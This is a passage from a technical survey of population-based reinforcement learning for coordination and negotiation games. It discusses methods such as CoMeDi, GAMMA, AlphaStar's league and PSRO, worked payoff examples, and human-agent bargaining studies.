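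Their method, CoMeDi, adds mixed-play to prevent this. A game begins with actions drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to self-play, and training counts only the reward after the switch. A strange opening no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, so sabotage puts the member's own reward at risk. CoMeDi adds members one at a time, with each new member N maximising

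J(N, N) − α × J(N, M) + β × J_mix(N, M),

where M is the earlier member most compatible with N and J_mix is the reward from mixed-play. Like LIPO, CoMeDi uses the maximum.

The size of β affected the results of one test, in which two players on a line of five positions earned points by landing on the same spot and lost heavily if either stepped off the end. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the first and second conventions. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the second convention earned a perfect score when paired with a copy of itself. With β = 1, the second convention followed the same path as the first in 24% of games, so the pool lost some variety.

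In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on a CoMeDi pool, compared with 2.48 when the pool lacked mixed-play, 2.24 with an action-diversity pool and 2.08 with self-play. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had found, three followed a second convention and two followed a third, though the pool contained eight. Sarkar and colleagues think the agent scored higher partly because it was better at handling departures from any convention. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause many failures in this game.

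Mixed-play also requires more game steps in training. Loo and colleagues replace it with simulated games, using a learned model of the environment to continue self-play from situations that arose between strangers. This limits sabotage, and the number of real game steps grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

### Changing the partners' rewards

A designer can also make partners differ by giving them different goals. HSP, a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues that Loo and colleagues summarise, gives each partner a hidden reward on top of the ordinary one. If eₖ counts how often some event k happens, such as picking up a dish, a partner maximises

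r + Σ wₖ × eₖ,

with weights wₖ drawn at random for each partner. A second agent learns a best response alongside each biased partner, and both join the pool. The result is a set of partners with different habits and preferences, each paired with an agent that has learned to accommodate them. Sarkar and colleagues object that someone must first decide which events the rewards may depend on, which can be impractical in a complex environment.

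*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* combines this idea with TrajeDi. It trains a separate pool under each of several reward schemes, and the pools' best-response agents vote on every action. Voting would be risky in a negotiation because successive offers could follow different conventions.

### Generating new partners

A pool of fixed agents contains only as many partners as someone has trained. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, used a generative model to produce more. Their method, GAMMA, has three steps:

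1. Collect games played by the members of an existing pool, by people, or by both.
2. Train an encoder that compresses each game into a short list of numbers z, here 16 of them, and a decoder that predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. Before each training game, draw a new z at random, let the decoder play as the partner it describes, and train the agent to earn as much as possible with that partner.

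The training in step 2 rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder, with weight β, for straying from a standard bell-shaped distribution of z:

Σ log p(next action | z, game so far) − β × KL(q(z | game), N(0, I)).

KL measures the distance between the two distributions. The penalty keeps the range of z compact, so a value of z between those of two known players should also describe a plausible player.

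Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play 60-second games with nine agents in random order. The study used two kitchens. Counter Circuit allows several ways to divide the work. Multi-strategy Counter adds a choice between onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
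|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generated from that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Generated from that pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitator of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from the MEP pool and adapted to human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

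Generated partners helped in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though the gain over the MEP pool in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). In the eighth, the model trained only on human games scored lower than the simple imitator in Multi-strategy Counter, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.07). MEP produced by far the best plain pool for the two kitchens together. The fictitious co-play pool had only 24 partners, from eight runs.

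For the last row, Liang and colleagues adjusted the generative model using a small set of human games, then drew z from near the average human player. They put this agent's lead over the strongest baselines at 60% and 43%, but the figures in their table imply 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the agent trained with the human imitator was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

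In the CoMeDi rows, the pool contained no useful tomato strategy, so the agent trained on it never learned to use tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook working together can leave the kitchen in a state from which neither can recover, and Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi's training discourages a pool with both types. The mixed-play term is probably the cause, since a member gets no reward for continuing from a ruined position. Generating partners from the same pool raised the score only from 27.1 to 34.7, because the generative model had no tomato players to learn from. In the same kitchen, partners generated from the MEP pool led to a score of 88.3.

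Two newer methods search for difficult partners instead of drawing them at random. GOAT (2025) looks for them among GAMMA's values of z, and ROTATE (2025) repeatedly creates partners that maximize the gap between what the current agent earns with them and what it could earn.

### Extreme splits in the demand game

All the experiments above gave both players the same reward. Rahman and colleagues mention a related method for zero-sum games, but a division game falls between fully shared rewards and zero-sum ones, so the effect of these objectives there still has to be worked out.

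Let member i of a pool give xᵢ of the 10 units to the first seat, with xᵢ between 1 and 9. Every member collects 10 with its own copy, so only the diversity term affects where the members end up. Members with different conventions collect (10 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|)/2 on average, so minimising total cross-play means maximising the total distance between members. With the members numbered from the lowest x to the highest, that distance is

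Σ (2k − n − 1) × xₖ, for k from 1 to n.

The multiplier is negative for the lower half of the pool and positive for the upper half, so an objective that sums or averages over all pairs, like BRDiv, pushes half the members towards 1 and half towards 9, whatever the pool's size. In an odd-sized pool, the middle member's multiplier is zero, so it can stay anywhere between the two groups.

Two members with identical conventions collect the full 10 together, so no two members settle on exactly the same split. But even a tiny difference between their conventions cuts this total by more than half, so the members can cluster near each end of the range. If demands must be whole numbers, a pool of four ends up at 1, 2, 8 and 9.

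Because LIPO uses a maximum, only a member's nearest neighbour affects its penalty. A member between two others reduces its penalty by moving to the midpoint, and the outermost members move to the ends, until all are equally spaced. CoMeDi also spreads its members out, but adds them one at a time. If the first splits 5–5, the next two go to 1 and 9, and the two after that to 3 and 7.

| First-seat shares in a pool of four | Mean cross-play | Cross-play of most compatible pair |
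|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 9, 9 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| 1, 2, 8, 9 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 1, 3.67, 6.33, 9 | 2.78 | 3.67 |

The choice between a sum and a maximum affects what an agent learns. In the second seat of a one-shot game, its best demand against the pool at 1, 2, 8 and 9 is 8, which succeeds half the time and earns 4 on average. An agent that learns this demand would get nothing from any stranger who asks for more than 2. Against the evenly spaced pool, its best demand is 6.33, which still fails with a partner who wants an equal split. If the agent can learn about its partner during the game, however, the evenly spaced pool at least gives it practice with moderate partners.

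*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a comparable failure in a shared-reward game about meeting in corners. A pool with two members heading for corner A and two for corner B scores higher under both BRDiv and LIPO than a pool that covers all four corners. The LIPO scores are 40 − 40α for the first pool and 36 − 48α for the second, so no positive α reverses the order. But these scores seem to use the sum of cross-play rewards over all partners. If each member were penalized for only one partner, the second pool's penalty could hardly reach 48, because its four members' self-play rewards total only 36. The example may therefore not apply to the version of LIPO that Charakorn and colleagues use, which takes the maximum over partners instead of the sum.

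The even spacing also requires the objective to count both players' payoffs. A member with share x itself averages (10 − x)/2 against any partner with a lower share and x/2 against any partner with a higher one, however far apart the two shares are. If each member minimises only its own cross-play payoff under LIPO's maximum, the outermost members still go to 1 and 9, but all the others cluster around 5.

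A generative model might fill the gaps in a pool, but not necessarily with moderate bargainers. The decoder could turn the point halfway between a partner that demands 8 and one that demands 2 into a partner that demands 5, or into one that demands 8 or 2 at random.

### Refusing every deal with strangers

In the one-shot demand game, a member can't sabotage strangers because it acts before learning anything about them. Alternating offers make sabotage easy. Suppose every member divides the surplus equally but has its own opening offer, which works as a password. If the partner responds as expected, the member bargains normally. Otherwise, it refuses every offer until time runs out.

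The cross-play payoff is then zero, whereas even the honest conventions at 1 and 9 earn 1 unit between them on average. Both the sum and the maximum therefore favour the saboteurs, even though they all divide the surplus the same way. An agent training with them either learns the passwords, which are useless with anyone else, or earns zero whatever it offers and learns nothing about conventions.

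Sabotage is also harder to notice in bargaining than in a kitchen, where stepping off a line or blocking a corridor looks wrong, because a negotiator with a firm convention also refuses offers. A test could distinguish the two by having a scripted stranger offer each member the exact terms it accepts from its own copy. A firm bargainer should accept, while a saboteur would refuse.

Mixed-play should help here too, because a member that refuses after a strange opening might be turning down its own partner. But the tomato result suggests that mixed-play could also leave the firmest bargainers out of the pool. If the cross-play phase uses up most of the available offers or ends the negotiation, the members have no chance to recover, so training could favour conventions that clash only mildly.

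### Differences that matter in a negotiation

Training partners seem most useful when they differ in how much they demand, what fairness rule lies behind the demand, how quickly they concede, and how they respond to refusal. Rewarding partners for acting differently may produce none of these differences, since they can earn the whole bonus by offering the books and hats in a different order. Low cross-play scores are a better sign that partners make different demands, but they don't distinguish a partner that will never accept less than 7 points from one that would accept 5 after two refusals.

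Randomised rewards can produce such differences directly. In the example with a book, three hats and a ball, the best divisions gave the players 9 and 5, 7 and 6, or 6 and 7 points. If a partner's hidden reward is the total score minus b times the gap between the scores, the first division is worth 14 − 4b and the other two are worth 13 − b. A partner with b below 1/3 therefore prefers the largest total, and one with b above 1/3 prefers a nearly equal result. These are different fairness rules, and the offers each one leads to change with the items.

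Giving partners different hidden penalties c for each round of delay would make them concede at different speeds. A partner that can have 3 now or expects 5 after three more rounds should take the 3 if c is above 2/3 and wait if it is below. A hidden bonus for repeating an offer after a refusal would make some partners stubborn, and a penalty for doing so would make others yield. Sarkar and colleagues consider it a burden to specify the possible rewards in complex games, but it is fairly easy here because the rules already include shares, delays and refusals.

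McKee and colleagues' apple-collecting agents behaved more differently from one another when their preferences varied more, which gives this approach some support outside bargaining. But random rewards can produce duplicates. If b is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two thirds of the partners will prefer a nearly equal division. A designer would still need to test the partners against one another and remove those that add no new convention, while keeping any that divide the surplus in the same way but concede at a different speed.

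## Leagues and response loops in negotiation games

Most of the pools described so far stay fixed while the final agent trains against them, but in league training the pool keeps growing. Copies of the learning agents join it as frozen opponents, and some agents train only to find weaknesses in the others. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which produced four of the five negotiators in the human study mentioned earlier, adds best responses by a stricter routine. Researchers developed both methods mainly for competitive games, where an agent improves by finding and fixing its weaknesses. Others can also find weaknesses in a bargaining agent, but sometimes the best way for it to fix one is to concede.

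### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which each player sees only part of what the other is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent in plain self-play may keep switching among them and forget how to beat the ones it left behind. Training against every past version prevents this, but it wastes games on opponents the agent nearly always beats. The league therefore draws opponents by difficulty. If the learning agent beats a frozen opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is

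f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With p = 1, an opponent the agent beats in 20% of games is eight times as likely to come up as one it beats in 90%. With p = 2, it is 64 times as likely. An opponent that always loses never comes up. For agents that are struggling, the league uses x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

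Twelve agents learn at once, in three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, are the ones that eventually play people. They spend 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against all past players, drawn by difficulty. The remaining 15% go to past exploiters and to older main agents that they can no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters train only against the main agents. When one beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league freezes a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting network.
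- Six league exploiters train against all past players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares. After each frozen copy, they have a 25% chance of a reset.

Over 44 days this produced almost 900 frozen players. In smaller experiments, main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.

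The league also depended heavily on records of human play. Every agent started as an imitator of human players, and training penalised it for straying from that starting point. Without human data, the rating in the smaller experiments fell from 1540 to 149. The exploiters therefore searched for weaknesses near human strategies, a much smaller space than all the strategies the rules allow.

### Exploiters when a deal can fail

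StarCraft is zero-sum, so a main agent that loses to an exploiter's trick can look for a reply that beats it, and the exploiter then has to find another trick. In bargaining, the strongest exploiter demands nearly everything, and the main agent can do no better than give in.

Suppose an exploiter insists on 9 of the 10 units through several rounds of offers. A main agent that holds out earns 0, and one that accepts earns 1. Holding out might be worthwhile if it taught the exploiter to ask for less, but the league's copies are frozen, like the partners in fictitious co-play, so the main agent learns to accept 1. The next exploiter then finds that it can earn 9 by being just as stubborn, so training against exploiters has made the weakness worse.

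An exploiter can only exploit a main agent that reacts to it, either during the game or through later training. In the one-shot demand game, if the main agent always demands 5, a newly reset exploiter's best response is also to demand 5.

Drawing partners by difficulty puts more pressure on the agent to concede. Suppose difficulty is measured by the agent's share of the 10 units instead of its probability of winning, and its frozen partners demand 5, 7 and 9. The agent must choose one demand without knowing which partner it has.

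| Agent's demand | Earned against 5 | Against 7 | Against 9 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |

A demand of 3 gives the best average, but a demand of 1 gives the best worst case. Vinyals and colleagues describe their sampling rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case. In StarCraft, the rule keeps an agent from ignoring a rare strategy that would beat it, but here it pushes the agent towards accepting a small share. The partner who demands 9 always counts as difficult, because even a perfect reply earns only a tenth of the surplus and leaves that partner's weight at 0.9^p.

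An agent that always demands 1 scores better on surplus recovered than on its own payoff. The agent and its partners together collect 24 of the 30 units available, but the agent keeps only 3.

A better rule for bargaining would probably weight each partner by how much more the agent could gain from it. An agent demanding 3 could earn 2 more from the partner that demands 5, nothing more from the one that demands 7, and 1 more from the one that demands 9. Training would then concentrate on the partner that demands 5. ROTATE creates partners by maximising this possible gain in shared-reward games.

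Designers could also give exploiters explicit goals. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* does this and reports that its exploiters find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. In bargaining, the goal might be to find a partner that would accept an equal split but never reaches a deal with the main agent. All these league results come from StarCraft, though, so the case for changing the exploiters is based only on the payoffs.

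### The PSRO loop

PSRO replaces the league's mix of roles with a table and a rule for reading it. Li, Lanctot and colleagues, in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, applied it to negotiation. This is the 2025 conference version of their 2023 study, and *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* contains the appendices. The loop runs as follows:

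1. Give each seat a pool containing one policy, for example one that acts at random.
2. Let every policy in one pool play every policy in the other, and enter the average payoffs in a table. In Deal or No Deal, each cell came from 200 simulated games.
3. Apply a rule, called a meta-strategy solver, that turns the table into a mixture over each pool.
4. For each seat, train a new policy as a best response to partners drawn from the other seat's mixture. The partners stay frozen.
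5. Add the new policies to the pools, fill in the missing cells and return to step 3.

The rule in step 3 determines which earlier policies the new policy learns to respond to. Equal weights train it against all of them, as in classical fictitious play. If the rule uses an equilibrium mixture instead, the new policy learns to exploit weaknesses that the current pool does not yet exploit.

In rock-paper-scissors, a loop that starts with only rock adds paper, then scissors, and its pool then covers the game. In a division game, the loop can stop much earlier. If both seats start with random demands in the one-shot demand game, the best response is to demand 5, as calculated in the section on fictitious co-play. That demand earns more than random play against a random partner (2.78 to 2.04) and against a partner that demands 5 (5 to 1.67). The equilibrium mixture therefore puts all its weight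 on 5, and the best response to 5 is again 5. The loop stops with a single convention in its pool, and its agent has never met a partner that demands 7. If the starting policies had demanded 7 and 3, the loop would have stopped at 7–3 without adding any policies.

Alternating offers should produce more variety. The first new policy in each seat learns to demand 9, as in the earlier example with an untrained partner. Two such policies never agree, so the next policy trained as a best response may have to concede. The pool then contains hard and soft bargainers, though they may not differ in what they treat as a fair division.

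### Mixtures from the Nash bargaining solution

Li and colleagues compared 16 rules for step 3, several of them new. Their main proposal is to choose the mixture that maximises the Nash product, the point that Nash's theory of bargaining selects. For a mixture x over pairs of policies, with uᵢ the average payoff of player i and dᵢ its payoff without a deal, the rule maximises

Σ log(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ), summed over the players.

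Taking the logarithm turns a product that is hard to maximise into a sum whose every local maximum is also a global maximum. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all pairs, takes a small step in the direction that raises the sum fastest, and replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities. After t steps, its error is at most proportional to 1/√t.

That guarantee assumes that every pair of policies gives both players more than no deal would. Two clashing conventions in the demand game earn only the no-deal payoff, so the proof does not cover the pools that matter most here. The procedure may still work, because the mixture as a whole can earn more than the no-deal payoff even when some pairs in it do not.

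A mixture that scores well in the table can also be a poor source of training partners. Suppose the pool holds the conventions 7–3 and 3–7. A mixture that uses each half the time gives both players 5 on average, for a Nash product of 25, the same as an equal split. But this works only if both players switch conventions together. The new policy trains against partners drawn from the other side of the mixture, without being told which convention is in force. In a one-shot game, it faces a demand of 3 or 7 with equal probability. Its best response is to demand 7, which earns 3.5 on average. Half of its negotiations then fail, wasting half the surplus that the mixture recovered in the table.

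The rule did well in Colored Trails, a trading game on a board of coloured squares. Two proposers each offer to exchange chips with a responder, who accepts one offer or neither. The proposers see the responder's chips but not each other's. After the responder decides, a player can move to a neighbouring square by giving up a chip of that square's colour. Each player loses 25 points for every square left between its final position and a flag, and gains 10 for each chip it still holds. A player's payoff is its final score minus its starting score.

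Li and colleagues measured how far the average payoffs lay from the Pareto frontier. The version of the rule that chooses a mixture over combinations of policies came closest, by 3 points, and rules based on Nash bargaining took five of the top six places. The agents used ordinary reinforcement learning without search, so the mixtures probably explain the difference. The test used new boards but not new partners, so it is evidence that these mixtures lead a group of agents to trade efficiently with one another, but not that the agents would trade well with strangers.

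### Search with a model of the partner

Deal or No Deal is too large for the simple learners used in Colored Trails to play well, so Li and colleagues added search to step 4. Their method, Generative Best Response, adapts AlphaZero, the chess and Go program in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a tree search looks ahead. Chess and Go have no hidden information, but a negotiator doesn't know the partner's values, so another network learns to guess them from the agent's own values and the offers so far. It trains on earlier practice games, for which the true values are recorded.

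To choose a move, the agent runs 300 simulations of the rest of the negotiation:

1. Draw one possible set of partner values from the guessing network.
2. Draw one member of the partner pool, favouring those whose behaviour fits the partner's offers so far.
3. Play the negotiation forward against that imagined partner, preferring moves that have paid well or that the search has seldom tried. On reaching a new position, estimate its value with a network.
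4. Credit the result to every move along the way.

The agent then makes the move that the simulations tried most often.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. A pool member's probability is proportional to its weight in the mixture times the probability that it would have made each of the partner's offers. For example, three equally weighted members might have made the partner's first offer with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its second with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.04, so the second member now has a probability of 60%, although the first was the most likely after one offer. If a stranger bargains like none of the members, the calculation still matches it to the least unlikely one, because it assumes that the partner is in the pool.

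Against three fixed opponents, search reached high payoffs after far fewer training games than a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learner that estimates the value of each move. Against the strongest opponent, a DQN trained through self-play, the learning DQN never caught up with search. Learned guesses about the partner's likely values also became about as useful as exact calculations. But in each test the agent trained against the same opponent it later faced.

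In step 4, the designer can have the simulations score moves by the agent's own points, its own points less a penalty for inequality, the two players' total, or their Nash product. This choice matters a good deal in the study with people.

### Five agents and their human partners

The study paid players 10 cents a point. In one condition, 217 people played one another, and in the other, 129 people each played one game with each of five agents. Of the 483 human–human games, 482 ended in deals, and players averaged 6.93 points. Of the 547 human–agent games, 526 ended in deals.

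The self-play agent, a DQN, had no search and no pool. The four PSRO agents all trained with search but differed in several ways at once.

| Agent | Mixture in PSRO | Search maximised | Play with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comp1 | Spread-out correlated equilibrium | Own points less an inequality penalty | Drawn from its own pool |
| Comp2 | Spread-out coarse correlated equilibrium | Own points | Drawn from its own pool |
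| Coop | Equal weights | Nash product | Live search |
| Fair | Spread-out correlated equilibrium | Nash product | Live search |

In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a policy to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that neither gains by opting out before seeing the recommendation. "Spread-out" means that the rule picks the equilibrium that distributes its weight most evenly. None of the five agents used a Nash bargaining mixture, so the Colored Trails result has not been tested directly with people.

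The results, in points per game, were:

| Agent | Human's points | Agent's points | Average per player | Share of human–human level | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 89% | 38.12 |
| Comp1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 76% | 28.10 |
| Comp2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 83% | 33.13 |
| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 93% | 41.35 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 97% | 44.23 |

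Population training alone did not beat self-play. Comp2 is the closest comparison because it also pursued only its own points, and it did worse than the self-play agent both for itself and for the pair. The 95% intervals for average points per player overlap (5.33 to 6.12 for Comp2 and 5.82 to 6.56 for the self-play agent), so the safest conclusion is that the pool and the search brought no visible gain. Comp1's interval, 4.93 to 5.76, is entirely below the self-play agent's.

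The self-play agent also earned the most for itself, though its interval overlaps with Fair's. Li and colleagues attribute its score to aggressive play that reduced what people earned, and write that the competitive agents did something similar without overly exploiting anyone. Their results for Comp1 are evidence against this, since its human partners earned 5.14 points, the least of any agent's partners.

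Fair is named for producing the smallest payoff differences when playing other agents. When it played people, though, they finished 1.41 points ahead of it, by far the widest gap in the table. People did better with Fair than with one another, but someone who sent Fair to negotiate for them would have received about a point less per game than people averaged among themselves.

Across the five agents, the average per player was about 6.07 points, 0.86 below the human–human level. In games that ended in agreement, the gap was still roughly 0.63, so most of the loss came from deals that gave items to the player who valued them less, rather than from failed deals.

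These figures leave out games that ran past the two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of human–agent games and 6.3% of human–human ones. Counting them as failures would lower the agreement rates to about 82% for human–agent games and 94% for human–human ones. If the timeouts were spread evenly over the agents, Fair's share of the human–human level would fall from 97% to about 87%. Counting every timeout as a failure is probably too harsh, since the agents waited around 10 seconds before each move to seem more human, and some games may simply have run out of time.

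### What made Fair and Coop better partners

The appendices also report how the agents did with copies of themselves and with one another. The table shows the averages per player, with the middle column calculated from the published pairings.

| Agent | With its own copy | With the other four agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 5.26 | 6.18 |
| Comp1 | 4.97 | 5.18 | 5.30 |
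| Comp2 | 5.04 | 5.05 | 5.76 |
| Coop | 6.67 | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 6.52 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

Surprisingly, the self-play agent did worst with its own copy, even though self-play should have prepared it for that partner. It did much better with people, and it earned about 7 points against Coop and Fair. A plausible explanation is that it bargains hard, which works with partners that give way but fails against another hard bargainer. Its score with people may therefore reflect their flexibility more than its own.

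Coop did best with its own copy, which is the more familiar pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that Coop had overfitted to conventions learned among agents. Fair lost more than half a point with the other agents but did slightly better with people than with its copy.

It is hard to credit these two agents' results to the variety of their training partners, because Fair and Comp1 used the same rule for their mixtures and finished at opposite ends of the table, 1.39 points per player apart. They differed in what their searches maximised and in how they chose moves when playing people, and either difference could explain the gap. Fair's search maximised the Nash product, which rewards leaving something for the partner, and Fair updated its beliefs about that partner during the game. Comp1 played policies from its own pool. Coop shares both of Fair's advantages, so its result doesn't show which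 one mattered.

The researchers chose the five agents from a set of 113, using a table of their results against one another. They picked Coop for its high joint payoffs, Fair for its even ones, and the competitive agents for what they earned against strong opponents. The human results are therefore a new test of these five, but they don't represent PSRO agents in general. Testing a self-play agent rewarded for the Nash product and a copy of Comp2 that searched live would have done more to settle the question than testing another agent from the same set.

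### Self-play agents in Diplomacy

People adapt to a hard bargainer, and this may have hidden a clash of conventions in the study above. Computer opponents in the board game Diplomacy adapt less. In this game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. One player can support another's attack, but only with an order that exactly matches it. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they must coordinate through habits that both sides recognise.

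In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version, it averaged 78% against top human players after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should score one seventh, or 14.3%.

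| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent | Score with the roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

If the agents differed only in skill, the stronger one should score above 14.3% and the weaker one below it, as in the last row. In the other three rows, both score below 14.3%. Six agents with the same habits have an advantage over any outsider, even one trained by the same method with a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate training runs may converge to different equilibria.

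This is the clearest sign here of incompatible conventions between agents with competing interests, but it concerns how the surplus is divided, not how large it is. The seven scores always add up to the same total, so the others gain whatever the outsider loses, whereas in a negotiation both sides would lose.

The agent that started from human games learned in much the same way as DORA, but scored more than three times as much among six SearchBots. It did best when its candidate moves still came from a frozen model that imitated human players, and when training stopped early. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extends this approach with methods that limit drift from human conventions during self-play. AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play served a similar purpose. If a bargaining agent will mostly meet people,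 records of human negotiations could supply a starting convention, since nothing in a league or PSRO steers training toward one that people use.

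## Inferring a partner's convention or averaging over those seen

Fictitious co-play, diversity objectives, leagues and PSRO differ in the partners they supply, but all train an agent to earn as much as possible on average with partners from a pool. An agent can reach a high average by working out which partner it has and responding to that one, or by settling on a single way of bargaining that does tolerably well with everyone in the pool. These two solutions can lead to very different results with strangers.

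### What the training objective rewards

The objective of fictitious co-play extends easily to a pool whose members come up with unequal probabilities p(π). The agent's policy σ should then maximise

Σ p(π) × J(σ, π), summed over every π in the pool,

where J is again the average reward. Suppose the agent can't use anything its partner has done, either because both sides move only once or because its network has no memory. It must then treat every partner alike. For such an agent, meeting a random member of the pool is the same as meeting one partner that picks among the pool's demands at random, so its best policy is the best response to that mixture.

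An agent that remembers the game can use Bayes' rule after every move to update the probability that its partner is each member of the pool, as the search agents of Li and colleagues do. The Bayes-optimal policy weights the partners by these probabilities and chooses the action that earns the most over the rest of the game, including the value of whatever the action reveals. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe this approach as treating the partner's strategy as a hidden part of the environment. A network with memory could learn to act as if it calculated these probabilities, because that would raise its training reward.

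Averaging over the conventions seen in training and inferring the current partner's convention are both solutions to the same objective. Inference helps only if the agent has a memory, stays with the same partner long enough to use what it learns, and can see behaviour that differs between partners.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

Suppose the partner always demands 3, 5 or 7 of the 10 units, with equal probability. In a single round, the agent does best by demanding 5, as calculated earlier. The agent then earns 3.33 units on average, and the pair recovers 60% of the surplus.

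In a ten-round game with the same partner, the agent sees the partner's demand after each round. An averaging agent demands 5 every time. An inferring agent also opens with 5, but from the second round on it demands exactly what the partner leaves.

| Partner demands | Averaging agent earns | Inferring agent earns | Agent told the type earns | Surplus recovered with the inferring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
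| 3 | 50 | 68 | 70 | 98% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 7 | 0 | 27 | 30 | 90% |
| Average | 33.3 | 48.3 | 50 | 96% |

The inferring agent loses only 1.67 units by not knowing the partner's type in advance, all in the first round. If it met a new partner every round, it would do no better than the averaging agent. Three fifths of its advantage over the averaging agent comes from conceding to partners that demand 7, and the rest comes from demanding more from partners that demand 3.

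Inference loses more of the surplus if the agent sees only whether a deal succeeded. When an opening demand of 5 fails, the partner must be demanding 7. When it succeeds, the partner could be demanding 3 or 5, and the agent can find out which only by risking a demand of 7. With m rounds left, the agent earns an average of 6m − 2.5 if it runs this test and 5m if it stays at 5, so the test is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain. Over ten rounds, the agent then earns 46.7 on average and the pair recovers an average of 93% of the surplus. Partners that demand 5 lose a round to the test even though the first deal had already divided the full surplus.

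### Partners from outside the pool

An agent could score 48.3 with this pool in at least two ways. It might be a classifier, which matches the partner's first demand to the nearest of 3, 5 and 7 and keeps the corresponding reply for the rest of the game. Or it might follow a complement rule, claiming in each round whatever the partner's last demand would have left. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either and the score doesn't distinguish them.

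They give different results against a partner that demands 6. A classifier that groups this partner with the 5s demands 5 in every round, and since the demands add up to 11, they never make a deal. If it grouped the partner with the 7s, they would make a deal in every round after the first. The complement rule demands 4 and earns 36 of a possible 40. Exact Bayesian updating gives no guidance, because no member of the pool ever demands 6 and so every member's probability falls to zero.

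The complement rule also has a weakness. Suppose the partner takes turns, demanding 7 in odd rounds and 3 in even ones. This is a fair convention, and an agent that inferred it would earn 5 a round on average with nothing wasted. The complement rule lags one round behind, so it demands 3 when the partner demands 3, and 7 when the partner demands 7. Half the rounds fail and the other half give the pair a total of 6, so together they get 30% of the surplus. They would have got 40% if the agent had always demanded 5, so in this case adapting is worse than averaging.

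Two agents that both follow the complement rule can also fail together. If one opens with 5 and the other with 7, they demand 3 and 5 in the next round, then 5 and 7 again. Their joint payoff alternates between 0 and 8, so they recover 40%. The inflexible agents A and B averaged the same over the two seatings in cross-play, so adapting has gained this pair nothing.

The agents could break the cycle by sometimes repeating their last demand. If each did so half the time, there would be a 50% chance each round that only one of them moved, and their demands would fit from then on. Over ten rounds they would recover 84% on average. But with a frozen partner, repeating a demand only delays the right reply, so training against a frozen pool removes this useful habit, much as self-play removes slack.

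### Tests that distinguish inference from averaging

These failures suggest which held-out partners to use. The table shows what an agent would earn in ten rounds under each rule if the classifier grouped 6 with the 5s and 8 with the 7s.

| Partner | Always demands 5 | Classifier | Complement rule | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the pool (average) | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50 |
| Demands 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
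| Demands 8 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Alternates 7 and 3 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 50 |
| Demands 3 for five rounds, then 7 | 25 | 33 | 45 | 50 |

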